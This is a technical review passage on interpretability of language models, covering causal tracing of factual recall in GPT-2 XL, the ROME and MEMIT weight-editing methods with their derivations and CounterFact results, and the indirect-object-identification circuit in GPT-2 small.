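Meng and colleagues also made the stronger conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. They based it partly on a 2021 study of BERT, which they cite as finding that swapping layers barely changes a model's behaviour. Hase and colleagues cite the same study as showing that arbitrary swaps greatly damage a model. Both could be true if only some swaps are harmless, but then the study only weakly supports treating all the middle layers as interchangeable.

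Causal tracing measures where a trained model uses information, not where the model could have stored it, so it can't settle Meng and colleagues' hypothesis. They tested the hypothesis by using rank-one editing to rewrite the weights of a single middle MLP layer. Hase and colleagues later found that a fact's trace doesn't predict which layer is best to edit.

### What a ten-layer window measures

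The MLP result depends on restoring ten layers at once, about a fifth of the layers in GPT-2 XL. Researchers call these ten layers a window and plot their joint effect at the middle layer. A peak at layer 17 therefore shows only that the ten layers around it have a large joint effect, not that layer 17 matters more than its neighbours.

Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window of layers together with restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. They corrupted the input with noise and measured effects in probabilities, as in the original experiments. For windows of three layers, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as the peak from the summed effects; the ratio was 1.75 for five layers and 1.59 for ten. Restoring single MLP layers gave only a weak peak, around layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations for the larger joint effect. Several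 layers may together perform a computation that none could do alone. Restoring a window may also stop damaged information from re-entering between its layers. They recommend trying single layers first.

Restoring a window of layers can also shift the peak. Hase and colleagues point out that a ten-layer window centred on layer 1 covers only layers 1 to 5, because there are no layers below layer 1, while one centred on layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10. The result for layer 5 therefore includes the effect of more restored layers than the result for layer 1. When they used smaller windows on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, many peaks moved from around layer 5 towards layer 1, and others from around layer 24 towards layer 28.

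Even with five-layer windows, most facts had no sharp location. Hase and colleagues counted a trace as concentrated if at most three layers besides the peak reached half the peak's height. Only 74 of 652 facts met this standard. Some facts peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, so the average trace is a poor guide to any single fact.

### Noise compared with a different subject

A model never receives noisy embeddings in training, so its components may behave abnormally when it does. Meng and colleagues tried several alternatives, but all of them still used random noise. They included uniform noise, noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and corrupting one more token after the subject. The early site remained, although its effects were often smaller.

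Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another real one instead of adding noise to it. They built 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the same sentence about Kinkakuji Temple, which is in Kyoto. They then restored windows of five MLP layers at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL. The effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with a different subject, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a different subject.

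They also compared token positions. The table shows the summed effect at the last subject token divided by the summed effect at the middle subject tokens:

| How the researchers corrupted the subject | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| A different subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

In tests that added noise to the subject and measured the logit difference, the middle tokens mattered more than the last one. If the measure stays the same, replacing the subject instead of adding noise therefore weakens the evidence for particular layers but strengthens the evidence for the last token.

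Zhang and Nanda tested whether noise makes GPT-2 small behave abnormally, using sentences like the Mary and John example. Some of its attention heads copy the answer to the end of the sentence, and on clean prompts they put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". After the researchers added noise to the second "John", these heads put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the heads that normally control where they attend recovered only about half of the logit difference. The same restoration recovered all of it when the researchers had replaced the name instead. This suggests that noise can disrupt a mechanism as well as remove information, but the evidence comes from a different task and a smaller model.

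The comparison doesn't prove that the noise results are wrong, nor do Zhang and Nanda claim it does. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as those from noise. The two methods also test different things. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for Kinkakuji Temple hides components that respond to famous landmarks in general. Noise removes that shared property too, so restoring it can raise the probability of "Paris" by making cities in general more likely. Some of the gap between the two methods would therefore be expected even if noise did no harm.

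Li and Janson replaced the noise with a constant vector, trained so that the restored component would recover as much of the answer as possible. This tends to raise the scores and makes a low score more informative. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 of GPT-2 XL recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7%, down from 7.0% with noise. The late site is therefore more sharply localized than it appeared in the original traces, and three attention layers there had clear effects on their own.

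### Other facts and other models

The role of MLP layers at the subject has held up better than the precise location. One reason to doubt even that role is that the model may have answered some of the test questions correctly without recalling a fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, note that a model could complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" simply because the name looks Swedish. They examined the 1,209 facts that, by their count, lay behind the original conclusion. In 510 cases the model probably relied on such shortcuts, and 365 facts were too obscure for it to have memorised.

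Saynova and colleagues then built separate sets of prompts for recall, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text, and traced them in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. Tracing again pointed to the middle MLP layers for recall prompts, but to late MLP layers at the last token of the prompt for guesses and shortcuts. The original sample had mixed recall with other cases, but the finding about MLP layers held when they removed the cases that probably didn't involve recall.

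Meng and colleagues found similar early sites in other models, from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, but in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers also mattered at the last subject token. A follow-up by the same group, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), attributes this effect in GPT-J to attention heads assembling the subject's name from its tokens. Freezing attention at the last subject token didn't change the trace.

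Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models and found strong effects from early attention in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on them. They also cut the paths through the layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table shows how far this reduced the average indirect effect:

| Model | MLP path cut | Attention path cut |
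|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.5% | 31.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.6% | −0.1% |

By this test, MLP layers matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues nevertheless concluded that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers. They argued that information can bypass a frozen attention layer, and they preferred a test in which they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. They then measured the share of the model's top 50 predictions that were words that often occur with the subject. Zeroing early attention substantially reduced this share in the Qwen models, but also in LLaMA-3.2-3B, so the difference doesn't match model families exactly.

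The zeroing test is weak evidence that attention layers store the facts. As with any zero ablation, some of the damage may come from the zeros themselves. Blocking early attention also keeps the word "Space" from reaching the MLP layers at "Needle", which would make the building hard to identify even if those layers stored all the model's facts about it.

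## Editing facts by changing MLP weights, 2022

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis about the middle MLP layers by trying to write false facts into one of them. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix in one layer so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. In tests on several thousand false facts, the edited model usually gave the new answer when the prompt was rephrased and rarely gave it for similar subjects. The other editing methods they tried failed at least one of these two tests. Later in 2022 the same group published MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), which inserts up to 10,000 facts at once.

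### The second MLP matrix as a memory

ROME changes only the second of an MLP layer's two matrices, W₂, called W from here on. W takes the activations of the layer's neurons as input (6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL) and outputs the vector of 1,600 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues call the input a key, k, and the output a value, v. Geva and colleagues used "key" for one neuron's row of weights, but here a key is a pattern of activation across all the layer's neurons, so a fact doesn't need a neuron of its own.

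Suppose that training has stored many such pairs in W. With the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V,

WK ≈ V

The match is only approximate because a matrix with 6,400 columns can't in general store more than 6,400 pairs exactly. Meng and colleagues assume that W is the best compromise, meaning that it minimises the sum of squared errors ‖WK − V‖². A matrix that does so satisfies the equation

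W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

Treating W as a fit to K and V is a simplifying assumption, since training doesn't fit W this way and nobody knows what K and V are in a trained model. But the final formula needs only the product C = KKᵀ, which records how strongly each pair of neurons tends to be active together. Researchers can estimate C by running ordinary text through the model.

### Choosing the key and the value

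To store "Space Needle, located in, Paris", ROME first needs a key for the building. Meng and colleagues read the neuron activations at the last token of "Needle", the position that causal tracing had picked out, in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. The activations depend partly on the words before the name, so they put short random texts in front of it and averaged:

k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + "Space Needle")

The model itself generated the prefixes xⱼ, ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10 tokens. Without prefixes, ROME's overall score on the paper's main benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1, and using more prefixes or longer ones barely helped.

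The value v* is a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at "Needle". Meng and colleagues found it by gradient descent. They overwrote the layer's output with a trial vector z, ran the rest of the model, and adjusted z for up to 20 steps to minimise

(1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z(Paris | xⱼ + p) + D(P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′))

Here p is the prompt about the building's location, p′ is "Space Needle is a", and P_z is the model's prediction with z in place. The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more likely. The second term, shown without its weighting factor, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises any z that changes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is.

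The penalty matters because the key identifies only the building. The model hasn't yet processed the question at that point, so the value ROME writes for that key also affects answers about the building's architect or height.

### The smallest change that stores the new pair

No weights have changed so far. The last step is to find a new matrix W′ that maps k* exactly to v* and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as possible:

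minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k* = v*

This is a standard problem in least squares. Meng and colleagues solve it with a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector L with one entry for each of the layer's outputs. They look for the point where the derivative of

½‖W′K − V‖² − Lᵀ(W′k* − v*)

with respect to W′ is zero, which gives

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + L k*ᵀ

The old matrix satisfied WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting that equation removes V:

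(W′ − W) C = L k*ᵀ

If C has an inverse, then because C is symmetric,

W′ = W + L (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Putting this into the condition W′k* = v* determines L:

L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

The numerator is the gap between the value the layer should produce and the one it produces now. The change to W is rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. For any other key k, the layer's output moves by L times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. The edit therefore moves every output along the same direction, and the change is largest for keys that overlap most with k* when weighted by C⁻¹.

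To see what C does, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, and let the memory contain the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once, so C = diag(4, 1). The edit should map k* = (1, 1) to v* = (3, 1).

- The current output for k* is (1, 1), so the gap is (2, 0).
- C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), and its product with k* is 1.25.
- L = (2, 0) / 1.25 = (1.6, 0).
- W′ = [[1.4, 1.6], [0, 1]], which maps (1, 1) to (3, 1) as required.

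The output changes by 0.4 for the common key (1, 0) and by 1.6 for the rare key (0, 1). Counting the common key four times, the total squared change is 4 × 0.16 + 2.56 = 3.2. An edit that ignored C would change both outputs by 1, for a total of 4 + 1 = 5. ROME gets the lower total by changing the outputs for rare keys more than those for common keys. If C comes from Wikipedia text, this protects whatever is common in Wikipedia but gives no special protection to a rarely mentioned building whose key resembles the Space Needle's.

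Estimating C is the slow part of setting up the method. C has an inverse only if the sample contains at least as many independent keys as a key has entries, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that MEMIT's version of this step collects about 44 million keys per layer and takes 36 hours for GPT-J on a single graphics processor. About 32,000 keys, twice GPT-J's minimum, gave nearly identical results, while Llama 2 needed about ten times its minimum. ROME and its relatives therefore seem to need only a rough estimate of which keys are common.

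The code that Meng and colleagues released doesn't quite follow this derivation. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME* that it uses the averaged key in some places and the key without prefixes in others. The denominator of L is always positive when the same key is used throughout, but with two different keys it can come close to zero, which would make the change to W very large. They identified this mismatch as the cause of the occasional single edits that had wrecked a model. Correcting it changed ROME's score for separate edits from 89.4 to 89.2 on GPT-2 XL and from 89.3 to 92.2 on GPT-J, so the 2022 results don't depend on the error.

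### Editors that learn the weight change

ROME's main alternatives edited facts without first locating them in the model. The best known is MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. They chose in advance which matrices to edit (for GPT-style models, the MLP matrices in the last three layers) and trained small additional networks to compute the edit.

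MEND starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use. For one token, that gradient is also a rank-one matrix, δuᵀ, where u is the input to the weight matrix and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. For W, u is simply the key. A plain fine-tuning step at that token therefore changes W along the key itself, like the edit in the example that ignored C. MEND's networks take in u and δ and return altered versions ũ and δ̃, and the edit is

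W′ = W − α δ̃ ũᵀ

with a learned step size α. Working with two vectors instead of a full matrix keeps the networks small.

To train the networks, Mitchell and colleagues made thousands of practice edits. After each one, they checked whether the edited model gave the new answer to a rephrased question and how much its predictions changed on a randomly chosen, unrelated input. They then adjusted the networks to make the new answer more likely and the change on the unrelated input smaller. A trained MEND can edit GPT-2 XL in about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME, but training takes hours to days for each model.

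MEND handled single edits well but large batches less well. On BART, a small question-answering model, its success rate fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 edits made together. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), MEND's networks fit the model's original weights, so they work less well as successive edits change those weights. MALMEN, a later learned editor, can insert thousands of facts at once. *PropMEND* (2025) extends MEND by changing the losses used to train it.

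### Measuring an edit with zsRE and CounterFact

Researchers judge an edit by its efficacy (whether it works on the prompt used to make it), generalisation (whether it also works on paraphrases of that prompt) and specificity (whether it leaves other facts unchanged). Each is easy to achieve by itself. If the edit's new answer is "Paris", a model that gives that answer to every prompt has perfect efficacy and generalisation, while an unedited model has perfect specificity.

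Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), already a common benchmark for editing. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) had created it in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* for extracting facts from text by asking questions. A typical record contains a question about what year the Panzer 58 tank was commissioned, a paraphrase of that question, and an unrelated question about when a strike ended. On 10,000 of these records, ROME answered the edited question correctly 99.8% of the time. It did less well on paraphrases than versions of MEND and another learned editor that had been trained on zsRE.

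zsRE turned out to be a poor test of specificity. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before any edit, and between 23.2% and 24.9% after an edit by any of the methods. A question about a strike is very unlikely to show damage from an edit about a tank. The zsRE facts are also true, so the model may have half known them already.

For a harder test, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements. One record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two paraphrases of the prompt, sometimes preceded by an irrelevant sentence, and ten neighbourhood prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Historical Society. These organisations are likely to have similar keys, so an imprecise edit would probably move them to Glasgow too. The record also includes prompts for longer text,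 such as one about how to get to the university's headquarters.

The main scores are percentages of prompts:

- Efficacy score: the new object (Glasgow) is more probable than the old one (Ankara) on the prompt used for the edit.
- Paraphrase score: the same, on the paraphrases.
- Neighbourhood score: the old object is still more probable than the new one on the neighbourhood prompts.
- Combined score: the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

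These tests are lenient because they compare the probabilities of only two words. A model that gave Glasgow a probability of 2% and Ankara 1% would pass the first test, whatever its top answer was. Meng and colleagues therefore also reported the average difference between the two probabilities.

### How well ROME worked

The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records, with a fresh copy of the model for each edit.

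| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

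Both kinds of fine-tuning changed the same type of matrix as ROME, in a single layer that Meng and colleagues had chosen by trial. Plain fine-tuning also made the model give the new answer for most neighbours. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far any weight can move, left the neighbours' answers intact but often failed on paraphrases. The knowledge-neuron method of Dai and colleagues hardly changed the model's answers. MEND did worst after training on CounterFact itself, when the edited model gave the new answer for nearly every neighbour. MEND's training tests for side effects on randomly chosen inputs, which may be why it did not learn to leave similar subjects unchanged.

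ROME's neighbourhood score was only 2.7 points below that of the unedited model. Its paraphrase results look a little weaker when measured by probability. The new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and 62.7 points on paraphrases. ROME also had the highest combined score on GPT-J (91.5, against 68.7 for constrained fine-tuning) and on two smaller GPT-2 models.

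However, the neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject, so the neighbourhood score can miss errors that appear only when the subject is mentioned. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) put the edited statement in front of each prompt, as in "The Louvre is in Rome" followed by a prompt about a different landmark. This lowered the score even for the unedited GPT-2 XL, from 78% to 52%. The score fell from 76% to 14% for models edited with ROME, and from 71% to 38% for those edited with constrained fine-tuning. ROME's high specificity in the table therefore applies to text that doesn't mention the edited subject.

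Longer generated texts show how much else an edit affects. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, it wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond, so it had combined the new location with other stored information about Scotland. Other edits changed too much. After ROME changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, the model described the game in one sample as a long-standing part of Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift, and the penalty in the search for v* is meant to prevent it.

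Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, using 50 false facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times as likely to rate the constrained fine-tuning text as more fluent. The automatic fluency score, which mainly detects repetition, was almost the same for both methods (621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning), so it did not capture the difference in fluency that the volunteers noticed.

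### What the edits suggest about storage

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and generalisation peaked at layer 18, in the same middle range that causal tracing had highlighted. They took this agreement as evidence that they had understood where and how the model stores a fact. Their hypothesis does predict the agreement, but showing that a layer can hold a new fact does not establish that it held the old one.

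"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tested editing attention. It fine-tuned the attention weights in layer 33, where attention had mattered most in the traces, to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model repeated the new location on the original prompt, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it still described a symbol of France. The ROME-edited model described a symbol of Rome. This fits the idea that late attention only passes on what the MLP layers have retrieved. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the attention edit used constrained fine-tuning, which also generalised badly when applied to MLP weights.

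Meng and colleagues acknowledge several limits of ROME. It edits one fact at a time, and they intended it as a research tool, not as a practical way to update models. Its edits also work in only one direction. Changing the completion of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change the completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a second edit because the key comes from the subject's name and the second prompt doesn't contain it. Meng and colleagues had not studied logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and they warned that an edited model will still make up plausible details.

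### From one fact to 10,000

The obvious way to insert many facts is to apply ROME repeatedly. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, this worked on GPT-J for about 10 facts and started to fail at around 32. MEMIT instead solves for all the new facts together. ROME's requirement that the new pair fit exactly becomes one more set of squared errors to keep small:

minimise Σ(old pairs) ‖W′k − v‖² + Σ(new pairs) ‖W′k − v‖²

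If the columns of K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and values, the solution is

W′ = W + R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

R contains the differences between the desired and current values. C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, where λ sets how much the old pairs count. Raising λ improves specificity and fluency but lowers efficacy and generalisation. The researchers used λ = 15,000 for GPT-J.

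In the 2×2 example, with C₀ = diag(4, 1), this rule maps k* to about (2.11, 1) instead of (3, 1), closing a little over half of the gap. In return, the common key's output moves by only 0.22 and the rare key's by 0.89. The total squared error, including the remaining gap, is 1.78, compared with 3.2 for ROME.

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers. For GPT-J these were layers 3 to 8, where freezing the MLP outputs had made the largest difference in causal tracing. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the change to the residual stream at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of that change, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. It reruns the model between edits because changing one layer alters the keys in the next. Spreading the change keeps the edit to each matrix small, which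 earlier work had linked to more robust results.

These are the scores after 10,000 CounterFact edits to a single copy of GPT-J:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 | 618.4 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 589.6 |
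| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 619.9 |

MEND left the model almost unchanged. Fine-tuning inserted the facts but ruined the model's ability to write. MEMIT inserted nearly all of them and kept the text fluent, though the neighbourhood score fell by about 10 points. On the larger GPT-NeoX, it reached a combined score of 82.0. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours to make the 10,000 edits, compared with 98 seconds for MEND.

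ROME's result in this table is probably too low, because it comes from the code with the mismatched keys. In *Rebuilding ROME*, 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J gave a combined score of 57.5 with the original code and 80.2 with the corrected version.

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, separated MEMIT's two changes to ROME, the softer objective and the spreading of edits over several layers. When they inserted one fact into one layer, the two objectives performed almost equally in GPT-2 XL (combined scores of 89.6 for ROME and 89.5 for MEMIT) and in GPT-J. In Llama 2, ROME's exact constraint generalised somewhat better. They also derived a version of ROME that inserts many facts at once, and it performed much like MEMIT on up to 10,000 edits.

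Spreading the edit across layers mattered only for large batches. With all the changes in one layer, MEMIT still worked for about 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and 4,000 in GPT-J. One MLP matrix can evidently store far more new facts than a few corrections require. This makes a single successful edit less surprising, and therefore weaker evidence that the original fact was in that layer.

The MEMIT researchers also tried two more realistic uses. They updated GPT-J with the results of the November 2022 United States elections, and the new facts carried over to 94% of paraphrases. They then taught it which constellations 289 stars belong to, raising its accuracy from 53% to 86%. Some kinds of fact were harder to change than others, and every method they tested had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays. MEMIT's edits are also one-directional, like ROME's.

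Both methods assume that a fact has a subject and that the subject's last token is the right place to edit. This suits statements about landmarks and athletes better than common sense. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to judge whether statements such as "Sunglasses block sun" are plausible. Tracing these models showed strong effects at the verb and object as well as the subject. MEMIT did relatively poorly when it edited only at the subject. When the researchers applied it at other words and changed how they chose the layers, it beat fine-tuning by about 11 points on the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, on both of their test sets.

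## The circuit for indirect object identification, 2022

In November 2022, Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, tried to explain a whole behaviour instead of a single stored fact. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference without the other heads. Harder tests showed that this explanation was incomplete, partly because some heads take over when researchers remove others.

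### The task and a simple algorithm for it

Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, so Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification, usually shortened to IOI. Three steps are enough to solve it:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The test sentences came from 15 templates, with names, places and objects filled in at random and the repeated name sometimes first and sometimes second. Over 100,000 sentences, the average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, and its average probability was 49%.

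Despite these averages, the model fails for a noticeable share of the names, including Lisa. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm found this by running the model on all 9 million sentences that fit the templates with the repeated name first.

The researchers chose the task partly because it looked easy to explain. In a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, they called this approach "streetlight interpretability" and warned that most behaviours are probably harder to interpret.

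"Interpretability in the Wild" removed a head by mean ablation, replacing its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Taking a separate average for each template kept grammatical information the same. An earlier version averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, and removing the heads that detect repeated names then seemed to have almost no effect.

### Path patching

Removing a head shows its total effect, including whatever it does through later heads. To reconstruct an algorithm, Wang and colleagues also needed to know which heads affect which others directly. They developed path patching for this. Suppose a researcher wants to measure the direct effect of head h on a receiver r, which could be the query of a later head or the final residual stream:

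1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again with h's output replaced by its value from the three-name sentence. Hold every other head's output at its original value, but let the MLP layers and layer normalisation respond. Record the value that r would take.
3. Run the original sentence once more, replace only r with the recorded value, and let everything after r respond. Measure the change in the logit difference.

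Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route from h to r that passes through another head, leaving only the route through the residual stream and the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

The researchers worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They found seven groups of heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

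| Group | Heads | Position where they act | Where they mainly attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
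| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | names |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | names, in varying patterns |

### Name movers and the heads that direct them

Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on the logits. The three name movers pushed the output towards "Mary". On average they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81).

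Wang and colleagues also checked the name movers' weights. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. For the name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is strong evidence that the name movers copy whatever name they attend to. The next problem was to explain why they attend to "Mary" and not "John".

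The researchers looked for the answer in the name movers' queries. "Mary" comes before any name has been repeated, so its keys probably contain little that is specific to the task. Path patching into the queries identified the four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). When the researchers replaced these heads' contribution to the queries, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

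The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from "John" in two ways. They could pass on a token signal, which identifies the name to avoid, or a position signal, which identifies the place to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, has the same repeated name as the original but in the other position. These are the resulting logit differences:

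| Token signal | Original position signal | Swapped position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits the table well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The average error is 7% of the baseline. Position has more than twice the effect of the name. With both signals reversed, the model's output favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

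### What the position signal contains

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first one from heads that wrote it there. Path patching into their values led to two duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and two induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John". (The table's other duplicate token head and other two induction heads have fuzzier attention patterns and act mainly through the S-inhibition heads' keys.)

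Swapping the position signal in these earlier heads caused a drop at least 88% as large as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but not its position caused a drop less than 8% as large. The earlier heads therefore supply the position signal, while the S-inhibition heads presumably read the name directly at the second "John".

An induction head would normally make "went" more likely after the second "John", because "went" followed the first. In this circuit, its output mainly marks where the first "John" was. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the two main induction heads show the usual behaviour on repeated random tokens, and used path patching into their keys to find the previous token heads they rely on. They didn't work out how the induction heads encode a position, and they left out some checks of the weights for lack of time.

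"Interpretability in the Wild" hypothesized that the position signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because adding text at the start of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57. This rules out a signal based on absolute position, but not one based on the order of the names, which the added text also left unchanged.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal values into a small number of learned features. They found that three features in attention layer 5 had a notable effect on the logit difference. All three responded to a repeated name according to whether its first occurrence came before or after "and".

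Kissane and colleagues then tested this idea without the autoencoder. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with values from another sentence. That sentence had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but the first occurrence was still on the same side of "and". The patched model kept 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting these outputs to zero counts as 0%. When the values came from a sentence that differed from the original only in using "alongside" instead of "and", the model kept 43%.

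That is good evidence against the distance explanation. It also shows how much the circuit may depend on the test sentences, since all 15 templates join the two names with "and".

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that the signals attention heads use to communicate in this task often lie along only a few singular vectors, or main directions, of the heads' weight matrices. This makes the signals easier to separate from the rest of the residual stream.

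### Heads that lower the right answer

Unlike the name movers, the two negative name movers lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it copies the wrong name.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general role. If earlier layers predict a token that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour a second "love", and suppressing it leaves more probability for "war". When McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

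Removing the head's direct effect made the model slightly underconfident instead of slightly overconfident, which fits the hedging idea. But McDougall and colleagues didn't establish why such heads form during training. In the Mary and John sentence, "Mary" is also a copied word, so the head lowers the word's logit even though it is the right answer.

### Removing the name movers barely hurts

Several groups in the circuit contain heads that seem to do the same job. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three known ones at once. They expected this to destroy the behaviour, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

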